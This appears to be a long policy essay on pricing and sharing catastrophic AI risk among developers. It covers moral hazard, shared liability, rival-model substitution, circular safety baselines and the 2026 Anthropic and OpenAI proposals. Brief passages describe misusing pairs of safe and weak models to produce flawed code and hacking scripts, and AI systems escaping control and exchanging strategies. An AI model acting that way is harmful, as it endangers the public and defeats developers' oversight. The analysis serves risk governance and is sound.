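Suppose two business partners can each work an extra hour. Each hour costs the partner who works it $60 in effort and adds $100 to their joint income. If both work, they gain $80 in total. If they split the income equally, each gets only $50 for working their own extra hour, so neither works. If they split it 75 to 25, only the partner with the larger share works. For both to work, each must get at least $60 of every extra $100, which adds up to at least $120, more than the $100 available.

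Border (2004) explains the general proof in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. Nobody can tell which member slacked off, so when output drops, each member's pay must drop by enough to deter that member from slacking. With two partners, total pay must fall by about twice the lost output. But if pay must add up exactly to output, it can fall only by the lost output.

An outsider can solve the problem by keeping some of the money. Suppose the partners get $70 each if the extra income reaches $200, and nothing otherwise. A partner who stays idle while the other works saves $60 of effort and loses $70, so both work, and the outsider keeps $60. But if one partner expects the other to stay idle, he will do the same, because working alone would earn him nothing.

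The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose two developers split the cost of any harm equally, and each could spend $60 million on a measure that removes $100 million of expected harm. Each measure would save its developer only $50 million, so neither developer would buy one. If each paid for the whole harm, both would buy their measures, but the regulator would collect twice the cost of the harm.

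Holmström's result applies only when payments depend on the joint outcome alone. A regulator that can inspect each developer's filters can do better, which is why dividing the $20 billion among unfiltered developers worked. Much of the care a developer takes is harder to inspect than a filter, so Holmström's result still matters for AI.

Shapley shares can give too weak an incentive even when the regulator has complete information. Suppose the two complementary models, which are dangerous only together, create a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so each developer's Shapley share is $5 billion. If a safeguard at either company would remove the whole danger for $6 billion, it is worth buying, but neither developer will buy it to save $5 billion. Marginal charges of $10 billion each would give the right incentive, even though they sum to twice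 the expected harm. One developer would buy the safeguard, and the other's charge would then fall to zero.

Whether charges add up to the harm therefore matters for the cap, but not always for incentives. To give the right incentive, a developer's charge must fall by more than a worthwhile safeguard costs when the developer adopts it. Charges that meet this condition may sum to a quarter of the harm or to twice the harm.

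### Shared liability for AI companies

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes making AI companies pay for one another's disasters. A company can lose no more than it owns, and the largest disasters could cost far more than that. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI-assisted pandemic could be worse. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". Its victims go without compensation, and it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

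Under Friedman's scheme, the company that caused the catastrophe would pay first, normally until it had nothing left. All the other frontier companies would then cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. For example, if the damage was $500 billion and the company responsible could pay $100 billion, its rivals would owe $400 billion. A rival that accounted for 30% of the rivals' combined riskiness would owe $120 billion.

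Friedman bases his proposal on the guaranty funds that American states use to protect insurance customers. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state pay part of its outstanding claims. Friedman would divide the bill among AI companies by formula, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does when it charges banks to insure their deposits. The formula might use each company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

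Friedman expects companies to watch one another under the scheme, because each would have money at stake in its rivals' conduct. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

In the example of the five substitutes, suppose each developer can pay $200 billion, the catastrophe costs $1 trillion, and courts hold the company whose model the terrorist used liable. Without shared liability, the five together expect to pay 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, so agreeing on filters that cost $5 billion isn't worthwhile for them. With shared liability, they expect to pay 2% of the full $1 trillion, or $20 billion, so the agreement is worthwhile.

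Shared liability also turns careless rivals from a benefit into a risk for a developer. An unfiltered rival reduces a developer's charge to zero under marginal charges, but under shared liability it exposes the developer to a future charge.

But a developer would still save nothing by acting alone. If the rivals divide the remainder equally, each of the five developers owes $200 billion whichever model the terrorist uses. A developer that installs a filter can no longer be the one responsible, but the terrorist would use a rival's model and the developer would still owe $200 billion. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, which would restore some incentive to install a filter. But none of the three measures he suggests would fall when a company installs one, so the formula would also have to include safeguards.

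Friedman replies to the concern about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others share the cost, by arguing that a company would lose everything before its rivals paid anything. He adds that companies will have more reason to put pressure on a rival they suspect of becoming reckless. But he admits that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law, since rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold anyone responsible.

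### Evidence from nuclear power and insurance

The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Since Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, every nuclear plant operator has had to help pay for losses from a major accident at any other plant (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Only after the Three Mile Island accident four years later did the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer that requires membership of the institute. Trout thinks shared liability for AI would make the companies' common interest plainer but might not be enough to make them act on it.

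Trout prefers compulsory insurance that would push the developers towards forming their own mutual insurer. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, but the nuclear dates support his doubt. His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), credits the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of government action. The insurers and researchers who want shared liability don't always treat it as an alternative to insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), for example, recommends both a mutual and residual liability.

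Evidence from insurance guaranty funds is more direct but mixed. *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan) compared American states by who bore the cost of failed life insurers. Where taxpayers did not pay, insurers' portfolios had less overall stock-market risk, which fits the idea that companies watch each other when they will have to pay for failures. *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (Mayers, Lee and Smith) found that property and liability insurers held riskier assets after states introduced the funds, though the increase was significant only for insurers owned by shareholders.

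Both findings can be true, because making rivals pay may work better than making taxpayers pay even if either may encourage more risk than no guarantee at all. Part of the danger may not carry over to AI. A guaranty fund gives an insurer's customers less reason to check that the insurer is sound, but the victims of an AI catastrophe may never have been the developer's customers. However, the frontier AI companies are mostly owned by shareholders.

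A newer study, *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025), suggests that rivals may respond by leaving instead of monitoring. It compared how solvent home insurers behaved in states where another insurer was failing with how they behaved elsewhere. They sold less insurance in the affected states and were more likely to leave, even when the failure had nothing to do with a natural disaster. The fall in premiums was more than twice as large in states that did not let insurers deduct the payments from their taxes. In New York, where the payments don't depend on particular failures, the study found no significant effect.

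When an insurer fails, most states divide the bill among other insurers by market share, so an insurer that shrinks in time owes less. Friedman's scheme would also divide the bill afterward, but according to risk. A careful, wealthy AI company might therefore move abroad or hold back products when a rival looked shaky, just when its influence over that rival would be most useful. Collecting contributions in advance, as the FDIC and New York do, would reduce this incentive but require someone to estimate the size of the risk beforehand.

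### Collusion and barriers to entry

Shared liability works only if competitors talk to each other, which competition law exists partly to prevent. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. However, a promise to delay a dangerous model until every company has tested its safeguards also protects the companies from a rival's better product, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the companies made it for safety or to avoid competition.

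Companies with a common reputation may also hide problems together. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both. According to Trout, they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The nuclear institute could also be tough, and once leaked damaging information to the federal regulator to force out a plant owner's senior executives. The institute's threats were effective because a regulator stood ready to act, and a similar institute for AI would need similar backing.

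New companies would face the largest barrier. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion is assigned 5% of a $400 billion remainder. It would owe $20 billion, ten times its value, for an accident it had no part in, and investors might refuse to fund it. Established companies would also have reason to keep it out, since it could cause a disaster but could pay little of the bill. They might welcome a rich newcomer that would take on part of their shares, so the scheme would favour rich companies more reliably than careful ones.

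A regulator could exempt small companies, but then a wrongdoer might use a small company's model, and nobody would share the cost. The original problem of judgment-proof companies also returns for the worst catastrophes. Once the damage exceeds what the whole industry owns, a larger disaster costs the companies nothing more.

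## Whether rival models are really substitutes

A charge for added risk falls to almost nothing only if other models already supply the danger. The example of five perfect substitutes assumes this, but it may not hold for real models. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon may try one model after another, but someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it, and a system can escape its developer's control without any wrongdoer.

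### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues set three conditions for perfect substitution in misuse, which apply only when the two models are equally capable. They don't claim that the list is complete, and they doubt some of the conditions more than others.

They call it "questionable" whether wrongdoers would know about the competitor's riskier model, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. If a well-known company dropped its safeguards, people who had never heard of the riskier model might find the help they wanted in a product they already used.

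The same conclusion applies to easy switching, although switching probably takes little effort in most cases. The most likely exception is switching from a closed model, which people access through its developer, to an open-weight model, which they may have to set up and run themselves.

Williams and colleagues think wrongdoers would probably gain something from using the two models together, because models with different strengths may do more harm in combination.

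If wrongdoers don't know about other models or can't easily switch, marginal charges rise above zero, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that when one of the five models becomes unavailable, 70% of the wrongdoers who would have used it find another that serves them just as well, and the rest give up. Each developer's attributed risk is 0.4%, so its marginal risk is 30% of that, or 0.12%. The five marginal charges then sum to 0.6%, which is 30% of the 2% total risk and close to the one third in the part-substitutes case.

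### What two models can do together

The conclusion about combining models draws on older experiments. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired frontier models of the time, which refused malicious requests, with weaker open models, which usually complied but often lacked the skill. They used these pairs to try to produce code with deliberate security flaws, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets.

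The pairs of models succeeded far more often than either model did alone. The largest increase was in writing working flawed code. Neither model did this in more than about 3% of attempts on its own, but together they did it in over 40%. The frontier model's safeguards did not fail, because it received no malicious requests.

Success rates generally rose as either model improved, so Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow. But the gains varied. Two of the open models each succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, and pairing them with a frontier model doubled one's success rate but barely improved the other's. The researchers also relied on GPT-4 to grade the code and on another model to write the programming problems, and none of the tasks came close to a catastrophe. The experiments show that models can be complements, but not how often they would be for the worst kinds of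 misuse.

Complementary models undermine the usual argument that a danger is already out there. Suppose an unguarded open model poses a 0.2% risk alone, a guarded frontier model poses none alone, and the two together pose a 1% risk. The frontier developer's marginal risk is then 0.8%, but it would be zero if the open model did not exist.

Now suppose a second company releases a frontier model that is equally dangerous in combination with the open model. Removing either frontier model alone would no longer change the risk, so both frontier developers' marginal charges fall to zero. The open model's developer has a marginal charge of 1%, since the danger disappears without its model. The charges add up to the total risk, but one company bears all of it. The Shapley shares would be 0.73% for the open model's developer and 0.13% for each of the others. Frontier models may therefore be substitutes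 for one another and complements to a weaker model that anyone can download.

### How closely open-weight models follow

The assumption that rival models are equally capable is often wrong for the most advanced abilities. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. That lag indicates how soon an ability that a closed developer controls becomes available without controls.

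Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

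Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies between open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

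A general index may be a poor guide to any one danger, so tests of hacking are more useful here. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The four-month lag came from 70 narrow tasks that each tested a particular skill. The seven-month lag came from simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself, and AISI treats that evidence as weaker because it used fewer networks than tasks.

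Later figures don't show the gap closing further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different set of tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

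Safeguards did little to restrict these models. Those on Kimi K3 did not block requests for offensive hacking, according to The Decoder, and AISI found that refusals hardly interfered with its tests. Price is also unlikely to keep wrongdoers on closed models. At advertised prices, AISI's longest attack runs cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The switching condition therefore looks better supported in cybersecurity than the verdict of "questionable" suggests.

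### What the lag does to the "already out there" claim

A company can fairly say that early-2026 hacking abilities are already available to anyone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. At that level, closed models look like perfect or near-perfect substitutes.

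The claim that rival models are substitutes fails for newer abilities. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match these jumps and shouldn't be applied to other dangers. The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner, since OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison mainly showed that several open models were close to one another.

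A rival model's lag of a few months can account for a substantial share of the risk. Suppose a new closed model, released without safeguards, would create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month over a two-year budget period, or about 2.4% in all. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, releasing the closed model adds only those four months of risk, or 0.4%. If the open model takes seven months, the added risk is 0.7%.

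The early months may also matter more than the later ones. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities. If preparation halves the monthly risk after the first four months, the two-year total falls to 1.4%, but the closed model still adds 0.4%, now more than a quarter of the total.

If a developer keeps its lead by releasing a more dangerous model every four months, its latest model is always more dangerous than anything a wrongdoer can download, so it always adds some risk. "Already out there" would then be a poor argument about the model the company is deciding whether to release, though a good one about last year's.

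In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, four leading closed models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark) all scored between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about 152. But a wrongdoer can't necessarily substitute one closed model for another, because all four companies can refuse requests, monitor users and withdraw access. A closed rival would provide the same dangerous help only if its safeguards were also weak.

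Misuse of the newest abilities therefore most resembles the part-substitutes case, with a unique contribution that lasts for months and a shared one that lasts indefinitely. The evidence for this is fairly good in cybersecurity and weak in biology. Misusers might also combine models, which would make the models partly complements and could make the marginal charges too high instead of too low.

### Accidents among ordinary users

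If a company makes its chatbot more careful about medical advice, few ordinary users will leave to find worse advice elsewhere. The safeguard therefore reduces total harm by nearly as much as it reduces harm from that chatbot, regardless of what rivals do. Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks, which come from how AI changes institutions and incentives, may also grow as more people use risky models.

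If a company closes, its customers will probably go to a rival. Suppose five equally careless companies each serve 100 million people, and each year their chatbots contribute to one serious injury per million users, or 500 injuries in total. If one company closes and its customers move to the other four, the total is still 500, so the company's marginal harm is zero by the usual definition. But if it stays open and halves its injury rate, there are 50 fewer injuries a year.

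Competitor clauses concern safeguards, so the relevant comparison is between a company's product and a safer version of it. On that comparison, accidents that injure users resemble the independent accidents, and a rival's carelessness is no reason to cut protection. This is the clearest of the cases, although most such injuries would fall below the threshold for a catastrophe. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that a power company put in charge of its equipment, where a single accident could be much larger.

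### Loss of control and shared flaws

A system may escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, before it has any customers. Each company that trains its own frontier system runs this risk separately, so the total risk grows with the number of developers, and it is again natural to start by treating the accidents as independent.

It is doubtful that rival models fail independently, because they are trained in similar ways. A model trained on another company's outputs may also pick up flaws along with skills. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models have correlated failures. A new model that shares its rivals' flaws adds less risk than one that fails independently.

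The middle row of the table shows a partly shared risk, which falls between the earlier cases of five independent accidents and a single unsafe training method. Each developer has a 1% risk of its own, and there is a separate 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all five systems fail.

| Source of each developer's 2% risk | Total risk | Marginal risk of each | Sum of marginal charges | Chance that two or more fail |
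|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 9.61% | 1.84% | 9.22% | 0.38% |
| Half shared | 5.85% | 0.95% | 4.75% | 1.10% |
| All shared | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Correlation lowers the total risk, but it lowers the marginal charges faster. When half the risk is shared, the charges still add up to about four-fifths of the total, so a regulator relying on them would make a tolerable error.

The correlation in the last column also makes it more likely that several systems fail in the same period. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. If several escaped systems could cause a disaster that one could not, the developers would partly be complements, and each one's marginal risk could be larger than the table suggests.

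Loss of control probably falls between independent accidents and partial substitutes, but this is the least certain of these judgments. Nobody has measured how strongly catastrophic failures at different companies would be correlated, and ordinary benchmark errors are only a rough guide to that correlation.

### What a company can know about its rivals

A company that relies on substitution has to assess the rival's model and safeguards, and show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues find that safety frameworks don't explain how companies would do any of this.

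Misjudging a rival's model or its safeguards can lead a company to protect its own model less. If the company overestimates what the rival's model can do or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it will think that the dangerous capability is already available. Safeguards are easy to underestimate because companies keep some of them confidential, testers may not notice others from the model's behaviour, and different techniques may give equal protection. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards, and competitive pressure gives them a motive to believe that a rival's are worse.

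Open-weight models should be the easiest rivals to assess, since anyone can download and test them. Even so, a change in Epoch AI's matching rule moves their estimated lag behind the leading models from four months to six, and AISI's tests put it between four and seven. Closed rivals are harder to assess because outsiders see only the released product with its safeguards on, and the company may be holding back a stronger model. Some companies have evaluated one another's models, which could help, but this requires the rival's cooperation.

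The charge should reflect uncertainty about whether rival models are substitutes. Suppose a company is 80% sure that an unguarded rival model already offers wrongdoers everything its own would without safeguards. Dropping its safeguards adds nothing if it is right and a 2% risk if it is wrong, so the expected addition is 0.4%, or two-fifths of a 1% budget. The company would have to be at least 95% sure to claim an addition of 0.1% or less.

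## Baselines that every developer defines by pointing at the others

Even if a company could measure its rivals' models perfectly, those rivals might be judging their own safeguards against the company's. When every developer uses the others' conduct as its baseline, the baseline is circular, and safeguards can weaken across the industry without any company exceeding its baseline.

### A rule that picks no level of risk

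In a simple version of the rule, a regulator charges each developer only for the amount by which its risk exceeds that of its riskiest rival. If rᵢ is developer i's standalone risk, then:

charge of developer i = rᵢ − (largest r among its rivals), or zero if that is negative

Suppose five developers pose risks of 3%, 2.9%, 2%, 1% and 1%. The last four are charged nothing, because each has a riskier rival. The riskiest developer is charged 0.1 percentage points, the gap between its risk and the next highest. The industry's total charge always equals this gap, because only one developer can be riskier than all the others.

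If the models are substitutes and a wrongdoer picks the most helpful one, the total risk is 3% and these charges equal the marginal charges. If the risks are independent accidents, the total is about 9.5%, but the rule still charges the industry 0.1 percentage points.

If every developer's risk rises by two points, to 5%, 4.9%, 4%, 3% and 3%, the charges still sum to 0.1 points, because the rule depends only on differences between developers. The rule identifies the worst developer, but it charges nothing to five developers at 10% each, just as it charges nothing to five at 0.1% each.

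It also gives developers little reason to be careful. The riskiest can avoid its charge by cutting its risk to 2.9% and gains nothing by cutting further. The two developers at 1% can relax their safeguards until they reach 3% and still be charged nothing. If all four safer developers did this, the total risk would stay at 3% for substitutes but rise from 9.5% to 14.1% for independent accidents.

Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". When companies compare themselves with competitors, the least responsible company in effect sets the baseline for the industry. One defector could lead many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time.

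### Ten small releases

Under the strict rule, the slide stops at the riskiest developer's level, since any developer that went past it would be charged. But companies apply a looser rule. OpenAI's clause permits a change that does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and Anthropic's old clause relied on the increase being small.

Suppose the companies treat any increase in risk of up to 0.2 percentage points as too small to matter, and their models are substitutes that each carry a 1% risk. One company releases a model with a 1.1% risk, a rival follows with 1.2%, another with 1.3%, and so on. After ten releases the risk has doubled to 2%, though each release added only 0.1 points, half the limit.

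A regulator that recorded every charge would see that the ten add up to a full percentage point, but a company applying the tolerance doesn't count its rivals' earlier increases. If the baseline had stayed at 1%, the third release would have broken the limit, because it would have been 0.3 points above the baseline.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that wrote the competitor clauses, calls this pattern "risk creep". Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" dynamic. The Forum also notes that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model. No company appears to have formally used its clause, so nobody has observed either kind of shift.

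The slow version is probably harder to correct. Williams and colleagues expect a slower public backlash when risk rises gradually, though researchers, campaigners or journalists might still notice, particularly after a visible accident. The two versions can also reinforce each other, because small releases raise the risk of the riskiest model and the other developers can then let their own risk rise towards the new level.

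### OpenAI's promise to stay more protective

If two companies both promise, as OpenAI does, to stay more protective than any rival they cite, neither can cite the other to justify taking more risk, but both can still cite a careless third company. If that company's model carries a 3% risk, the two careful companies could each raise their risk from 1% to 2.9% and keep their promises. If the careless company then let its risk rise to 5%, the others could raise theirs to 4.9%.

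With a larger margin, the other companies' risk could still rise with the careless company's, but more slowly. If each company promised to be no more than half as risky as the rival it cited, the others could raise their risk only to 1.5% in the first step and 2.5% in the second.

The promise also concerns safeguards, but what matters is the risk that remains after them. Suppose a rival's model would carry a 4% risk without safeguards, and the rival's safeguards remove half of that, leaving 2%. OpenAI then builds a more capable model that would carry a 6% risk without safeguards. Its normal safeguards would remove 95% of the risk, but it lowers them so that they remove 60%. OpenAI's safeguards are still more protective than its rival's, but its model carries a 2.4% risk. If a third company with the same promise then built a model with a 9% risk without safeguards and removed 65% of it, the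 remaining risk would be 3.15%. Each company would have removed a larger share of the risk than the one before it, yet the remaining risk would have gone up each time.

OpenAI's wording allows this because the clause does not require the rival's system to be as capable as OpenAI's own. The ban on meaningful increases in risk would rule out a jump from 2% to 2.4% if 0.4 points counted as meaningful, but it would not rule out the same rise in four or five steps that were each too small to count.

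So the promise slows the slide and may prevent it from starting among equally careful companies. To stop the slide, a company would need a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on what any rival does, such as Anthropic's commitment to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

### Comparing with the safest rival

A developer could instead compare itself with its safest rival. In the example with risks of 3%, 2.9%, 2%, 1% and 1%, the charges would be 2, 1.9, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points, a total of 4.9. Every developer above 1% would have a reason to reduce its risk to 1%.

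Amodei describes a voluntary version, the "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He concedes that the method works better for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore inducing rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and that its idea of the "top" is still badly inadequate.

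That last complaint applies to any baseline made of rivals. Comparing developers with the safest one pulls the others towards it, but if all five are at 3%, nobody is charged. The Frontier Model Forum's suggested remedy has the same gap. The Forum proposes that developers commit to safety standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this possible. This would prevent any one company from falling behind the others, but not all of them from lowering their standards together, unless "current" meant the standards on a particular date.

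### Baselines that do not follow rivals

The table compares five baselines, assuming five developers that each start with a risk of 1%. Each figure is the charge to one developer, in percentage points. In the last column, ordinary websites begin to offer some of the help that the models give, which accounts for 0.3 points of each developer's risk.

| Baseline | At the start | All five rise to 2% | Only a rival rises to 2% | Websites offer some of the help |
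|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safest rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The world as it was in 2023 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Today's sources other than AI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A limit of 1% set by an outside body | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last three baselines show the common rise.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in stating which kind of baseline they use. It recommends that they state it, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This is milder than requiring a baseline fixed at one date, but a company that has to name its baseline can't quietly change it between reports.

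Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic's model would still cross the threshold if rivals released equally capable models tomorrow. But this baseline applies only to whether the model counts as dangerous. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, the policy still allows an argument about how much risk the model adds, given what rivals are doing.

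The wording also avoids one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections, that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack was 1% in 2023, cheaper laboratory equipment has since raised it to 1.4%, and AI has raised it further to 1.7%. Compared with 2023, the risk is 0.7 percentage points higher, and more than half of that increase is unrelated to AI. Compared with today's world if it had only 2023's AI models, the risk is 0.3 points higher. Freezing only the AI models therefore gives a fairer figure than freezing everything, but someone has to estimate the risk in a world that doesn't exist, and that will get harder every year.

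The Forum also objects that a frozen standard could handicap a company whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and it doubts that developers could keep to one without industry-wide or international standards. This objection is fair for a company acting alone but weak against a regulator that holds all the rivals to the same date.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using a baseline of sources other than AI. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of the required size. It excludes information that a model provides if the public can get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for large general-purpose models. A company can therefore point to a textbook or a website to claim the exclusion, but not to a rival's chatbot. New York appears to have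 adopted the same exclusion when it revised its RAISE Act largely along Californian lines.

This baseline changes with the rest of the world but ignores rival developers, so it removes the circularity. However, if people post a model's answers online, the developer of a later model could cite the website, and material that began as AI output would count as a public source. Because the exclusion concerns information, it also gives no guidance on a model that breaks into computers by itself. Neither state law uses the definition to cap risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy and addresses the Californian definition in separate documents.

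The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two comparisons with other models. One exempts a model from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This rival baseline can only loosen, because nobody can recall published weights. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a closed model could lose its protection against theft about half a year after release. Theft of such a model would add little risk.

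The code also lightens some duties, such as outside testing, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have had a full risk assessment in which its risks were judged acceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. These conditions keep the baselines from being circular, because somebody has to accept the reference model's risk on its own merits.

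Two weak points are that older models qualify without having passed the assessment and that the developer itself is the main judge of whether a risk is acceptable. In practice a company will know enough only about its own models, so its baseline will often be its previous release. If each new model passed a full assessment and then became the next reference, risk could ratchet up again in steps small enough for every assessor to accept.

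### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for common standards on 30 November 2026. Under either proposal, a company would have to meet a standard that doesn't depend on how its rivals behave.

Amodei outlined legislation in his essay and named five principles. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on both proposals, they are:

- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally;
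- mandatory tests and audits by the government or authorised third parties, with the power to stop a release, a training run or a deployment that poses an unacceptable risk;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors;
- capability thresholds with matching safety standards, and a ban on further training or deployment of models that fall short.

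The last principle would remove the circular baseline. If all five developers crossed a threshold together, all five would have to meet the standard attached to it, and none could use the others as its baseline. Amodei's reason for wanting a law resembles the argument about defectors. InfoQ reports him as saying that even if most frontier companies are careful, one that abandons its restraints could put the public at risk.

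Developers can more easily avoid the waiting period by improving models in small steps. It applies to models that are significantly more capable, and the obvious reading is more capable than earlier models. A company that released ten slightly better models might never trigger it unless the law measured each one against a fixed reference.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They also propose that developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it is making major safety decisions without knowing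 whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, which shows how the circular baseline affects a company.

OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. InfoQ reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures, which on a logarithmic scale were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. He suggested that companies agree on a threshold and promise not to cross it until they have reached specified milestones in monitoring and safety.

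A threshold on such a scale would show a rise shared by all developers, because 0.8 stays the same whatever rivals do. But perplexity measures ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in risk. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, since they come from its internal code.

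The larger difference is over who decides, since Amodei would rely on law and OpenAI on standards that the laboratories agree among themselves. Diario TI, citing The Next Web, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. If the developers decide when confidence in safety has improved enough to raise the limit, they could raise it together a little at a time, and the baseline would again be circular, this time for the industry as a group.

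Both proposals would set conditions for each developer separately, and neither appears to include a cap on total risk. But Thezvi notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum, so a legislature could add a cap.

### What an outside baseline costs

Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of what a company will do without a common rule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher standard of alignment and security. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and in the quoted passage he doesn't cite rivals' safeguards as a reason for it. He also says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a company's lead.

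Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. A company evidently can hold itself to a standard that doesn't depend on what its rivals do, but it will choose a less demanding one than it would accept if its rivals had to follow it too.

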